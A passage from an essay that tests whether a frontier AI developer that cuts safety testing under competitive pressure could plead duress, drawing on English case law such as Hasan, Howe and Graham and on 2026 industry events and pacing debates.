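Imminence is also a serious obstacle to this plea. A rival's release may be only two weeks away, but the feared catastrophe might follow months later or never. Anthropic's policy describes even the race that would endanger the public as a situation that has not arisen.

In *Hasan*, Lord Bingham required an almost immediate danger because people who have time usually have other options. The CPS gives the example of Batchelor, who could not plead duress because he could have gone to the police at any point in two and a half years. In two weeks, Developer A could warn the government, publish what it knows about the rival's safeguards or offer the rival its own test results. These steps might fail, but a company that has tried none of them cannot claim that an early release was its only option.

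English judges were once more flexible. In *Hudson and Taylor* (1971), two young women had lied in court because a gang had threatened to cut them up and one of its members was sitting in the public gallery. The Court of Appeal allowed the defence although nobody could have attacked them in the courtroom. But it also warned that a future threat might be too remote, and that people could not commit crimes merely to secure their "own peace of mind". In *Abdul-Hussain* (1998), the defendants had hijacked a plane because they feared that Sudan would deport them to Iraq to be killed. The court thought that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, English law would not have required her to wait for the Gestapo to knock on the door.

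*Hasan* narrowed this approach, and Lord Bingham expressly criticised *Hudson and Taylor*. For moral judgment, the Anne Frank example seems the better guide, because some disasters cannot be stopped once they are close. It would be foolish to make a developer wait until an engineered virus is spreading. It is more useful to ask whether the last good opportunity to prevent the harm has arrived. Developer A would have to show that its opportunity would close within eight weeks and that releasing early would help prevent the harm. The second point is hard to show because the rival will release its model whatever Developer A does.

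### A small chance of many deaths

Fear for one's own life does not excuse murder in English law. In *Howe* (1987), two young men had taken part in killings on the orders of an older man whom they feared. The House of Lords refused them the defence of duress and overruled *Lynch*. Lord Hailsham rejected the idea that the law should expect too little of an ordinary person told to take an innocent life. The House of Lords extended the rule to attempted murder in 1992, and the rule applies even to children. In LCCSA's *[2007] EWCA Crim 1251* (2007), a summary by a London solicitors' association, a 13-year-old who was too frightened to disobey his father could not use duress as a defence to murder.

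The rule would not apply directly to Developer A, because murder requires an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and the managers hoped that nobody would be hurt. Whether the rule applies depends on the offence, not on how many people are likely to die. Drivers such as Willer and Conway could plead duress even though fleeing by car can kill people. According to the CPS, duress is also available to people who conspire to commit murder.

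The reasoning behind *Howe* still has some force when a company exposes many strangers to a small chance of death. Suppose that cutting the tests short adds a 1 in 10,000 chance that Developer A's model contributes to a disaster that kills 50,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 50,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5. A frightened driver who mounts the pavement might run a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing one pedestrian, which is 0.001 expected deaths. By this measure, the release is 5,000 times as dangerous as the driving. It is also five times as dangerous as killing one person for certain, which, under *Howe*, duress does not excuse even when the killer acts to save their own life.

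Blame does not depend only on expected deaths. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000, nobody would die because of the shortened tests. Taking a remote risk with strangers' lives also shows a different attitude to them than deciding to kill one of them. A company that sells a million cars can be almost sure that some of them will kill people, but nobody calls this murder. Society tolerates the risk because cars are useful and manufacturers must follow safety rules. Developer A cannot use this argument as easily because it dropped the safety rule.

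*Howe* therefore does not ban small risks, but it makes the company's own losses look like a poor excuse for large ones. The young men in that case feared for their lives, whereas Developer A feared for its revenue. If the added chance were 1 in 10 million, the expected deaths would fall to 0.005 and the comparison with a frightened driver would be much fairer. But the managers could not know which figure was closer, because the tests they cut short were their best way of finding out.

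The same figures show what a developer must prove to justify an early release by pointing to a careless rival. Suppose the rival's model has a 5 in 10,000 chance of causing an equally deadly disaster if Developer A waits. An early release might draw users away from the rival and reduce that chance. The table leaves out the risk that would remain in Developer A's model after full testing and the tiny chance that both disasters happen.

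| What Developer A does | Added chance from its own model | Chance from the rival's model | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits and finishes its tests | none | 5 in 10,000 | 25 |
| Releases early and cuts the rival's risk by a tenth | 1 in 10,000 | 4.5 in 10,000 | 27.5 |
| Releases early and cuts the rival's risk by three-tenths | 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 22.5 |
| Releases early and does not change the rival's risk | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 30 |

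On these figures, an early release saves lives only if it removes more than a fifth of the rival's risk. Taking a fifth of the rival's customers might not reduce the risk by that much. If the danger comes from a few people who want to build a weapon, they can keep using the less protected model, and Developer A will have added a second source of danger.

Even in the favourable case, the people whom Developer A's model kills may be different from those it saves. The Law Reform Commission considered the case of a killer under severe pressure who saves more lives than he takes. If people agree that he did the right thing, he should go free because he chose the lesser evil, not because he acted under duress. English judges accepted a version of this argument in 2000, when they allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins. The operation would kill the weaker twin, but both would have died without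 it. The surgeons could show this with medical evidence, and a developer has no comparable evidence about its rival.

### The case for counting insolvency

The strongest argument for a wider rule is the harm people suffer when a company fails. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, studied experienced male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The workers' death rate in the following year was 50 to 100 per cent higher than otherwise expected. The long-term effect implied that a man who lost his job at forty would die a year or more earlier. If the law accepts a threat of broken bones as grounds for duress, it seems arbitrary to exclude a loss that can shorten hundreds of lives.

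The appellants' lawyer in *Dao* made a more general argument for widening the defence. He said judges do not need a strict list of threats because the other conditions would still exclude weak pleas. The accused must have had no reasonable way out, and a person of reasonable firmness would have to have been driven to do the same. Extending this reasoning to insolvency goes further than he proposed, but it would let a company explain its situation and leave others to decide whether it had held out long enough.

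AI developers can also argue that their failure would end valuable safety work. A careful company that closes loses its research teams, its unfinished tests and its influence over weaker rivals. Its model might pass to a buyer who cares less about safety. On this view, requiring the company to accept insolvency protects the public from a small danger now but exposes it to a larger one later.

In *Dao*, Lord Justice Gross replied that the other conditions are not a sufficient safeguard, because a defendant can easily assert a threat that a prosecutor can hardly disprove. Insolvency leaves better evidence than a spoken threat, since a company has accounts, loan agreements and board minutes. But companies have some control over how close they are to failure. If being close to insolvency excused lower safety standards, a company with large debts and little cash could expose the public to more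 danger than one that had kept a reserve, and investors would have less reason to fund that reserve.

The harm to employees is real, but it has other remedies. A company can give notice, pay severance or sell part of its business, and insolvency law in many countries lets it keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. The Pennsylvania workers lost jobs in a declining industrial economy, whereas engineers from a leading AI company would probably find work quickly. The company's cleaners and office staff might not, and they deserve help, but it is hard to see why strangers should accept a risk of death to provide it.

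The argument about safety work is again a lesser-evil argument. Developer A would have to show that its researchers would not continue that work elsewhere, that the work would prevent more harm than the untested model might cause, and that finishing the tests would have closed the company. If it could show all three, it would have a justification and would not need insolvency to count as duress.

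Insolvency should still affect how much people blame a company. The Court of Appeal took a similar approach to the woman who withdrew her true allegation, refusing her a defence but sparing her prison out of compassion. A developer that skipped a minor test to keep several hundred people in work deserves more sympathy than one that did so to protect its growth. Sympathy should shrink as the danger to outsiders grows, and a developer that imposed a risk like the invented 1 in 10,000 chance of 50,000 deaths would deserve very little.

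## Whether a developer that chose to compete can plead the pressure of competition

Developer A chose to build frontier models in a market where it could expect fast rivals, and it now complains about their speed. English criminal judges call it prior fault when defendants have exposed themselves to the pressure they later plead.

### The rule in *Hasan*

At Hasan's trial, the judge's last question to the jury about duress was whether he had voluntarily put himself in a position where he knew he was likely to be threatened. According to the House of Lords' summary of his account, Hasan had stopped working for the escort agency after a row in late 1999. But he was still the landlord of the woman who ran it, and he had accepted a car from her violent boyfriend as security for her unpaid rent.

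The Law Lords made the rule stricter than the judge's question. In the passage that e-lawresources' *R v Hasan* quotes, Lord Bingham said that a person loses the defence if he voluntarily becomes or remains associated with criminals when he knows, or "ought reasonably to know", that they may compel him to do something. So a defendant who never considered the risk loses the defence if a sensible person would have considered it. It also doesn't matter whether he could have foreseen the kind of crime he committed. Lord Bingham wanted to discourage people from associating with known criminals.

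The rule covers more than gang members. e-lawresources' *The Defence of Duress in Criminal Law* lists two cases from the 1990s in which defendants owed money to drug dealers, who then threatened them. The judges treated the defendants as having put themselves at risk of such threats.

Baroness Hale would have drawn the rule more narrowly, so that defendants lost the defence only if they could have foreseen that someone would force them to commit crimes. A woman who stays with a violent husband may know that he will force her to cook and clean, but have no reason to expect that he will force her to shoplift. Baroness Hale also distinguished people who choose to join a gang from those who form a relationship for different reasons and then find it hard to escape.

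Under the Model Penal Code, defendants lose the duress defence if they recklessly put themselves in a situation where duress was probable. To be reckless, they must have consciously ignored a substantial and unjustifiable risk. People who were only careless keep the defence, except against charges for which carelessness is enough. The Code's lesser-evils rule has a similar exception for people who recklessly or carelessly helped to cause the emergency. This exception matters for AI developers because they rely mainly on a lesser-evil argument. If a company carelessly helped to create the race, it could not use the race as a defence to a charge of carelessness.

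Contract judges also consider who created the weaker party's position. In *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), which the UK Supreme Court discussed, the liquidators of a collapsed company needed shareholders to approve a plan that would fund their work. The former chairman, James Ting, controlled enough shares to block the plan and opposed it with forgery and false evidence. With a court deadline close, the liquidators agreed to drop all claims against him. The Privy Council held this agreement invalid because Ting's own misconduct had left them no reasonable alternative. Times Travel, by contrast, had risked building its business on one airline's tickets, and the airline had not tricked it into doing so.

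### What the founders foresaw

Every business expects competition, so if expecting it were enough for prior fault, no company could ever plead commercial pressure. Baroness Hale's condition avoids this problem. Someone who opens a bookshop has little reason to expect that rivals will push her into endangering strangers, but several founders of AI companies wrote that they expected something like this.

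In May 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level general AI first. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter that described AI laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and called for a six-month pause. That July, he announced his own AI company, xAI.

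Anthropic's founders were at least as explicit. In a 2023 statement on safety, the company warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he and his co-founders have weighed AI's risks against its benefits since the company began. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls working on the risks as early as 2016 and facing the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all".

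These founders would lose the defence under Lord Bingham's rule and probably under Baroness Hale's, since they foresaw that competition would put pressure on safety in particular. This holds even though AI companies, unlike Hasan's associates, run lawful businesses. According to the New Law Journal (2008), Lord Justice Dyson held in *R v Ali* that judges should look at whether the risk of compulsion was foreseeable, rather than at the occupation of the person making the threats. He was speaking of threats of violence, which competitors do not make, but the same reasoning applies to pressure that founders could foresee.

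The founders of DeepMind have a better answer to the objection that they chose to compete, because hardly anyone else was trying to build general AI when they began in 2010. But Lord Bingham's rule also covers people who remain associated with criminals, and the founders sold the company to Google in 2014 and stayed in the field as the race developed.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories object that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it ...". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

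*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan and a co-founder of xAI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the signatories included both safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. It also reports the organisers' charge that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage.

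The signatories do not mention duress, but their main complaint contains both parts of prior fault, since they say that Anthropic knew the danger and chose to race. They unfairly say that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges, although it announced the February change publicly. The statement's introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but the statement condemns only Anthropic, on the grounds that only Anthropic portrays itself as a safety company. Hypocrisy may make Anthropic's conduct worse, but a rival that never promised to be careful has no better excuse for harming people.

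### The case for a careful entrant

Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Amodei said that Anthropic had always pursued a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development is possible and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He thought this worked far better if the company was at the frontier. He listed decisions that had lost Anthropic a lot of money or political goodwill, including its support for California's AI safety law, its strict filters against biological weapons, the delay of a powerful model called Mythos and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Anthropic, agreed that the company had made these sacrifices, though he thought other considerations had forced several of the decisions.

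The argument depends on the claim that the race would have happened anyway. In the document that sets out Claude's intended character, Anthropic describes its own existence as a "calculated bet", on the reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier. The timing supports the claim, since Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but chose not to release it, and OpenAI started the commercial rush with ChatGPT that November. But Amodei and several of his co-founders had earlier helped to build GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, at OpenAI, so they already had some responsibility for the race when they founded Anthropic.

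There is also some evidence that Anthropic improved the field. It published the first safety framework, and twelve other organisations had one by October 2025. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because governments were also asking for such documents. Developers also adopted clauses that let them relax safeguards when rivals do. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic, accepts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy. But CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month, which would leave little time for safety work before others catch up.

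The problem is more general, since nearly every entrant has made the same argument. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build advanced AI first, and Musk presented xAI as a more trustworthy alternative to OpenAI. Each company that joined to make the race safer became another rival for the companies already in it.

The careful entrant resembles an undercover police officer, who joins criminals for the public's benefit. The judges in *Hasan* left open how their rule would apply to such officers, and it would be harsh to treat them like any other gang member. But a police force chooses the officer, supervises the work and can end it, whereas an AI company decides for itself to compete and keeps the profits.

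Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, is unsure whether it can be moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

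The Model Penal Code's test is the fairest to a developer that entered carefully, because a person who takes a justified risk is not reckless. If Anthropic's founders had good grounds to think that their presence would make AI safer, they were not reckless to start the company. That defends their decision to enter but does little to excuse a later decision to cut safeguards. Developer A's founders might have had the same good intentions, but once the company skips its tests to keep up, it is no longer doing what justified its entry.

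### Founders, latecomers and employees

Prior fault is greatest for the companies that set the pace. OpenAI could not convincingly claim that ChatGPT's success forced it to hurry, since it released ChatGPT itself. A company that joined later for ordinary commercial reasons did less to create the race but had more warning. By 2023 anyone could read the founders' own predictions, so a company that entered after that knew what it was getting into. A company that joined to improve safety had a better reason, but that reason also makes it fair to hold the company to a higher standard.

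Managers who arrive after the founding cannot say that they merely inherited the problem, because they too chose to join, usually with more information than the founders had. The decision to compete also remains the company's own when its managers change, and outsiders harmed by Developer A's model need not care who ran the company when it was founded.

Suppose Developer A's chief executive tells a junior safety researcher to approve the shortened tests or lose her job. She faces an explicit threat from a particular person, so she is closer to duress than the company is. She also did not design its strategy, and she may have joined to make the models safer. But losing a job is far less serious than the violence that must be threatened for duress in English law. She would do better to refuse and to tell someone outside the company what is happening. Employees with no influence over the tests,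 such as cleaners, do not need an excuse.

### Whether prior fault lasts

In *R v Fitzpatrick* (1977), a man in Northern Ireland had joined the IRA, a paramilitary organisation. He said he had tried to leave and that its members then threatened him and his parents unless he took part in a robbery, during which one of the group shot a man dead. Lord Lowry refused him the defence of duress. *Duress in English law* quotes the judge as saying that someone who submits to such pressure cannot plead it even for his "continued but unwilling association" with the people who apply it.

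This rule sensibly makes people think before they join, but as a moral rule it is too harsh. Somebody who regrets joining and risks his life to get out deserves less blame than somebody who stays for the money. A permanent bar would also give developers no credit for trying to end the race. It seems fairer to let prior fault count for less as a company makes a real effort to leave or to change the conditions that trap it. Announcements alone should not count for much, because a real effort has to involve giving something up and make it easier for everyone to slow down.

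Anthropic's record since the summer of 2026 is mixed by this measure. In a significant change, Amodei's September essay called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and said that Anthropic had until then mainly invested in preventing risks. But the media scholar Dave Karpf observes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's public offering. Calvin's complaints also included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. The deals still bind the company, much as debts bound the drug users, and each new one makes it more expensive to stop.

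### What Developer A could have done instead

A plea of duress fails if the person had a reasonable way out, even if they were not at fault for coming under the threat. Developer A's managers compared only an eight-week delay and an immediate release, but they had several other options.

Developer A could shorten its delay by running only the tests for the most dangerous abilities. If it completes all its tests, it will release six weeks after its rival and, by its managers' estimate, lose a fifth of its revenue. If it finished the smaller set in four weeks, it would be two weeks behind and would lose about 7 per cent, assuming the loss grows evenly with the delay. The loss might not grow evenly, since customers may care most about who is first. But OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and remained among the leaders. The halt affected training rather than a release,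 so it probably cost less than Developer A's delay would.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public therefore waited about two months, as long as Developer A's tests would take. Amodei counts the delay among the steps that cost Anthropic a lot. Even so, Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the company raised more than $81 billion in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Waiting was easier because Mythos was well ahead of its competitors. Developer A's rival is two weeks away, but Developer A could still let a few trusted customers use its model while staff completed the tests.

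On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and set up board committees to review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Joining is a small burden compared with delaying a release. But none of these steps obliges a company to wait, so they would not have removed the pressure on Developer A. Karpf adds that banking inspectors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, which an auditor chosen by the industry cannot do.

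If all the leading companies paused together, none would fall behind the others. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. That makes it harder for any of the companies to say that its rivals would never agree.

The obstacle is competition law. The American Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back products looks a lot like a cartel. In 1978 a professional society of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court replied that nobody could defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful, and that only Congress could make an exception. This suspicion has some basis, since in 1969 the Justice Department accused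 American carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case by promising not to do so.

AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, which Hanley and Rao call a ruse (*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, 2026). They propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Developers can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and courts treat joint safety standards more leniently than agreements to limit output. An agreement on which tests to complete before a release would therefore be easier to defend than one on release dates. None of this could have been ready within two weeks, but Developer A had known about the race for years. A purely American pause would leave out Chinese companies, and Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*,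 2026).

A developer could lobby for binding rules. A law would solve the competition problem because it would bind everybody, as the Staffordshire pottery owners understood. But lobbying carries political risks. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

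Lobbying counts in a developer's favour only if it asks for rules that would slow the developer down. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, left out Amodei's ideas on pacing. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, explained that the ideas were so new that his team was still working out whether it could turn them into legislation. Mowshowitz (2026) reprints this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it wants. Critics also objected that the bill would override some state laws. Amodei later accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better. Chen (2026) reports in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that 26 state attorneys general want Congress to pass safety laws that do not shield the leading companies from competition.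 A developer that wants strict rules would therefore have allies.

A developer could stop building the most capable models and instead sell smaller ones, build products on other companies' models or work only on safety. No company as large as Anthropic or OpenAI has tried this, so nobody knows how much they would lose. Smaller companies have done it and survived. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to compete with OpenAI, but in 2024 most of its staff moved to Microsoft, which reportedly paid the company about $650 million. Inflection then turned to selling AI tools to businesses. The public gained little from its exit because its researchers continued their work at a larger rival.

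Anthropic replies that leaving would end its influence. After the White House accord, it commented that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark Amodei later listed among those the company could have handled better. The remark implies that only the leading developer can do useful safety work, but METR and university researchers do such work without building frontier models. A developer that left would lose some access and authority, but it would not have to close. By September, Anthropic had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and as a public benefit corporation it can legally weigh its public purpose against its shareholders' profits.

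A court would not expect Developer A to abandon its main business within two weeks. But it would ask why the company had not tried a shorter delay or a limited release, since both were immediately available and needed nobody else's consent.

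## What the test of reasonable firmness asks

A defendant who could not escape a threat can still fail in a plea of duress if he gave in too easily. English jurors judge this by comparing him with an imagined person of reasonable firmness, a standard the Court of Appeal first described in a murder case.

### The two questions from *Graham*

Paul Graham lived with his wife and with another man, King, who was violent. King put a flex round the wife's neck and told Graham to pull on the other end, and he did. Graham pleaded duress, which prosecutors at the time conceded he could do on a murder charge. The jury convicted him, and the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction. *Regina v Graham (Paul)* reproduces the two questions that Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, said jurors should have considered:

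- Was the defendant, or may he have been, driven to act because he reasonably believed something that gave him good cause to fear death or serious injury?
- If so, are jurors sure, on the prosecution's case, that "a sober person of reasonable firmness" with the same characteristics as the defendant would have refused?

The House of Lords' *Regina v Howe* (1987), which excluded murder from the defence, approved this test.

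Prosecutors must disprove duress, so jurors must acquit if they think both that fear may have driven the defendant and that a firm person might have given in. The judge who tried Hasan, the escort agency driver, told jurors at each step what they had to be "sure" of, in directions that Judiciary NI reprints.

Mr Justice Simon Brown adapted the two questions for duress of circumstances in the case of Colin Martin, the banned driver whose wife was suicidal. The CPS quotes him as saying that the defence succeeds if jurors answer yes to both. Taken literally, this would require the defendant to persuade them that a person of reasonable firmness would have done the same, but the CPS says clearly that the burden of proof stays on the prosecution.

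Lord Lane wanted an objective standard because other defences had one. A defendant who pleaded provocation had to show the self-control of an ordinary citizen, so one who pleaded duress should have to show "the steadfastness reasonably to be expected of the ordinary citizen in his situation". Graham had taken drink and drugs, and Lord Lane added that jurors must ignore any loss of resolve that this caused.

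### Why timidity does not count

The imagined person shares some of the defendant's characteristics, and the Court of Appeal's *R v Bowen* (1996) is the main authority on which ones. Cecil Bowen visited electrical shops some forty times, obtained about £20,000 of credit and repaid little of it. He said two men had threatened to petrol-bomb him and his family unless he got the goods for them. A psychologist put his IQ at 68 and found him abnormally suggestible, though the prosecution's expert thought he might be faking. The judge told jurors to imagine a person of Bowen's age and sex, and they convicted him. On appeal, his lawyer argued that the jury should also have considered his low IQ, because it might have made it harder for him to seek help from the police.

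Lord Justice Stuart-Smith dismissed the appeal. He could not see how a low IQ, short of mental impairment, made anyone less courageous. He thought a characteristic counts if it puts the defendant in a category of people whom jurors may think less able to resist, such as young people. A pregnant woman fears for her unborn child as well as herself, and a serious physical disability can make it harder for people to protect themselves. He also included recognised psychiatric conditions, such as post-traumatic stress that leaves a victim of long abuse unable to stand up to the abuser. He was less certain about sex, since many women would think they had as much moral courage as men. He thought only age and sex could matter in most cases.

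The test makes no allowance for a defendant who is merely more timid or pliable than other people. Stuart-Smith quoted an earlier case, *Horne*, in which the judges said it would be "a contradiction in terms" to ask jurors to imagine a firm person and then imagine that person as pliant. Doctors may explain a recognised condition to the jury, but may not testify simply that the defendant is easily frightened.

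This is hard on people who did not choose to be timid. According to the Law Reform Commission, its English counterpart proposed in 1993 that jurors should consider any personal characteristic that made the threat more serious for the defendant, partly because it thought it futile to deny the defence to weak people. The English commission later reversed its position and proposed that jurors disregard any characteristic that affected the defendant's capacity to withstand duress. The practical advantage of Stuart-Smith's compromise is that experts can examine a diagnosis. Almost anyone who has given in to a threat could call himself timid, and if that were enough, the requirement of firmness would exclude almost nobody.

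### What people would do and what people should do

Jurors applying "reasonable firmness" can either try to predict what most people would do under the same threat or decide what people may fairly be expected to do. The Australian case *Hurley and Murray*, which the Law Reform Commission discusses, leans towards prediction because it requires that a person of ordinary firmness "would have been likely to yield". Lord Lane's phrase about steadfastness reasonably to be expected is closer to a moral standard.

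The two readings usually give the same answer, but they differ when nearly everyone would give in to the threat. Suppose a gang corners a worker at a laboratory that stores deadly viruses and threatens to break his legs at once unless he opens the freezer. He knows they plan to release a virus in a city, but he opens the freezer. The police catch the gang before anybody is infected, so he is charged with helping to steal the virus rather than with murder. Suppose also that 95 out of 100 people would have done the same.

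He should go free on the predictive reading, because jurors can hardly be sure that a firm person would have refused when almost nobody would. They may well convict him on the normative reading, because it is fair to expect people to suffer broken legs rather than help kill thousands.

In *The Gist of Excuses*, Gardner defends the normative reading. He argues that people have an excuse if they lived up to expectations. By expectations he means the resilience or loyalty that a person in that situation should have shown, not predictions based on "our disappointing experience of human beings in general".

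One argument for the predictive reading is that jurors who have never faced a gang may demand a courage they lack themselves, and the 95 per cent figure would lead them to reconsider. The Law Reform Commission also reports the argument that criminal law should not enforce unrealistically high standards. But a purely predictive standard falls whenever behaviour gets worse. If every frontier developer cut its tests under pressure, each could cite the others as proof that a firm company would have done the same. The normative reading is therefore better for judging Developer A. What most people do is still useful evidence, because a standard that hardly anyone can meet, even with time to prepare, is probably unfair.

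The choice between the readings matters more outside a courtroom. The Law Reform Commission mentions the view that the reasonable firmness requirement is unnecessary, since a defendant must already have feared death or serious harm. If a company can plead a financial threat, that safeguard is gone, and the firmness requirement has to exclude most of the weak pleas.

### Dressler, Gardner, and Westen and Mangiafico

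Three accounts of why duress clears a defendant lead to different views of someone who chose a dangerous job. In the laboratory case, that person might be a security guard who knew when he took the job that criminals might want the viruses, unlike a cleaner who happened to have the key.

Joshua Dressler, an American scholar of criminal law, thinks that people who act under duress do not deserve punishment. In *Rationale of the Defense (as an Excuse)* (2018), a section of his textbook, he argues that they can still have criminal intent. The cleaner intends to open the freezer because he wants to avoid having his legs broken. Dressler thinks such a person should be excused because he lacks a fair opportunity to obey the law, an explanation he developed in a 1989 article. The person can still choose, but the threat makes the lawful choice so hard that it would be unfair to blame him for not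 making it.

On this account, the guard's job matters because of the opportunities it gave him. If he had training, an alarm button and colleagues nearby, he had a better chance to refuse than the cleaner did. If his employer gave him none of these, he was hardly better placed than the cleaner when the gang arrived, though he could have turned the job down. A frontier developer has had years to prepare for fast rivals, so it has little excuse on Dressler's account unless something unforeseeable happened.

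Gardner expects more of the guard, whatever his opportunities were. He imagines an inexperienced soldier at a checkpoint who expects a terrorist attack. When a motorist reaches for her documents, the soldier thinks she is going for a gun and shoots her dead. Gardner judges him by how level-headed a soldier in that post should be, while some philosophers would judge him by how level-headed he was capable of being. Gardner accepts that a recruit's role demands less than a sergeant's, but he thinks a soldier who could not meet the standards of his own role has only shown that he was unfit for it. The same goes for a guard who says he has always been easily frightened.

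Gardner would not let every role set its own standard. He thinks the law should not support the internal standards of roles that should not exist, such as that of a robber. People who think nobody should be building frontier AI could likewise reject the developers' own idea of normal conduct and judge the companies by what they would expect of anyone.

He also holds that people lose an excuse if they rely on it when deciding what to do. Duress excuses people only if they give in because the threat itself seems reason enough, and not partly because they expect a court to excuse them. This is awkward for developers that write competitor clauses into their safety frameworks, since these clauses set out in advance when managers may lower safeguards. A rule made for that purpose can only work as a justification, so the company has to defend it as the right policy.

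Peter Westen and James Mangiafico argued in 2003 that duress is a justification. On their view, jurors who find that a person of reasonable firmness would have given in are really finding that the defendant was entitled to give in. People may give some priority to their own safety over the interests of strangers, so an act can be justified even if it does more harm than it prevents. The guard has a weaker claim to this priority than the cleaner, because he accepted pay to protect the public from what was in the freezer.

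Their view would suit Developer A, which could then say that it did nothing wrong. But it revives Justice Dickson's worry in *Perka*, because every other developer in the same position could say the same. *Distinguishing Duress from Necessity* (2018), another section of Dressler's textbook, insists that duress should be an excuse. *Duress Is Not a Justification* (Huigens, 2004) agrees, while *Duress Is No Excuse* (Bergelson, 2018) rejects that label. *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress* (Kerr, 2026) says that theorists class duress as an excuse because people disapprove of the act and don't want others to copy it. That is a strong reason to treat a developer's plea as an excuse too, because its rivals could copy what it did.

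All three accounts can lead to a stricter judgment of someone who chose a dangerous role, but Gardner's does so most directly. It also applies best to companies, because outsiders can compare what a developer did with what its role required without knowing how much resolve its managers had.

### Whose firmness counts in a company

Graham was one man, whereas a company makes decisions through many people. Anyone judging whether Developer A showed reasonable firmness first has to decide whether to examine the chief executive, the board or an imagined well-run firm in the same market. The company's plea looks quite different in each case.

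There is some legal support for starting with the chief executive, because English judges have long attributed to a company the state of mind of the senior people who direct it. Suppose Developer A's investors have made clear to its chief executive that they will replace her if she waits for the full tests. She would lose her job, much of her wealth and the company she has spent years building. Plenty of chief executives would give in, so Developer A has a respectable plea on the predictive reading. The plea is much weaker on the normative reading, because she is well paid to make this kind of decision, and losing a job is a far smaller harm than exposing strangers to a dangerous model.

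Even a good excuse for a chief executive might not help her company. According to the CPS, a person who helps with a crime can be guilty even if the person who carried it out acted under duress. Similarly, outsiders could feel some sympathy for a chief executive who feared for her job and still blame the company that put her in that position. If her resolve set the standard, a company could also lower what people expect of it by appointing someone who gives in easily.

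The board is under less personal pressure. Its members usually have other work and income, and they can take advice, overrule the chief executive or replace her. A firm board would have asked about the two options that Developer A's managers ignored, a smaller set of tests and a first release to a few trusted customers. The directors would have a partial excuse if they had explored these options and found good reasons why neither would work, but almost none if they approved the release at a single meeting because the managers said there was no choice.

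Directors' duty to their company explains why they cared about the lost revenue, but it doesn't permit them to pass the company's risks on to people outside it. They therefore can't rely on that duty to argue that they showed firmness by protecting the company. Gardner gives the honesty required of company directors as an example of a standard that the law sets, whatever individual directors prefer.

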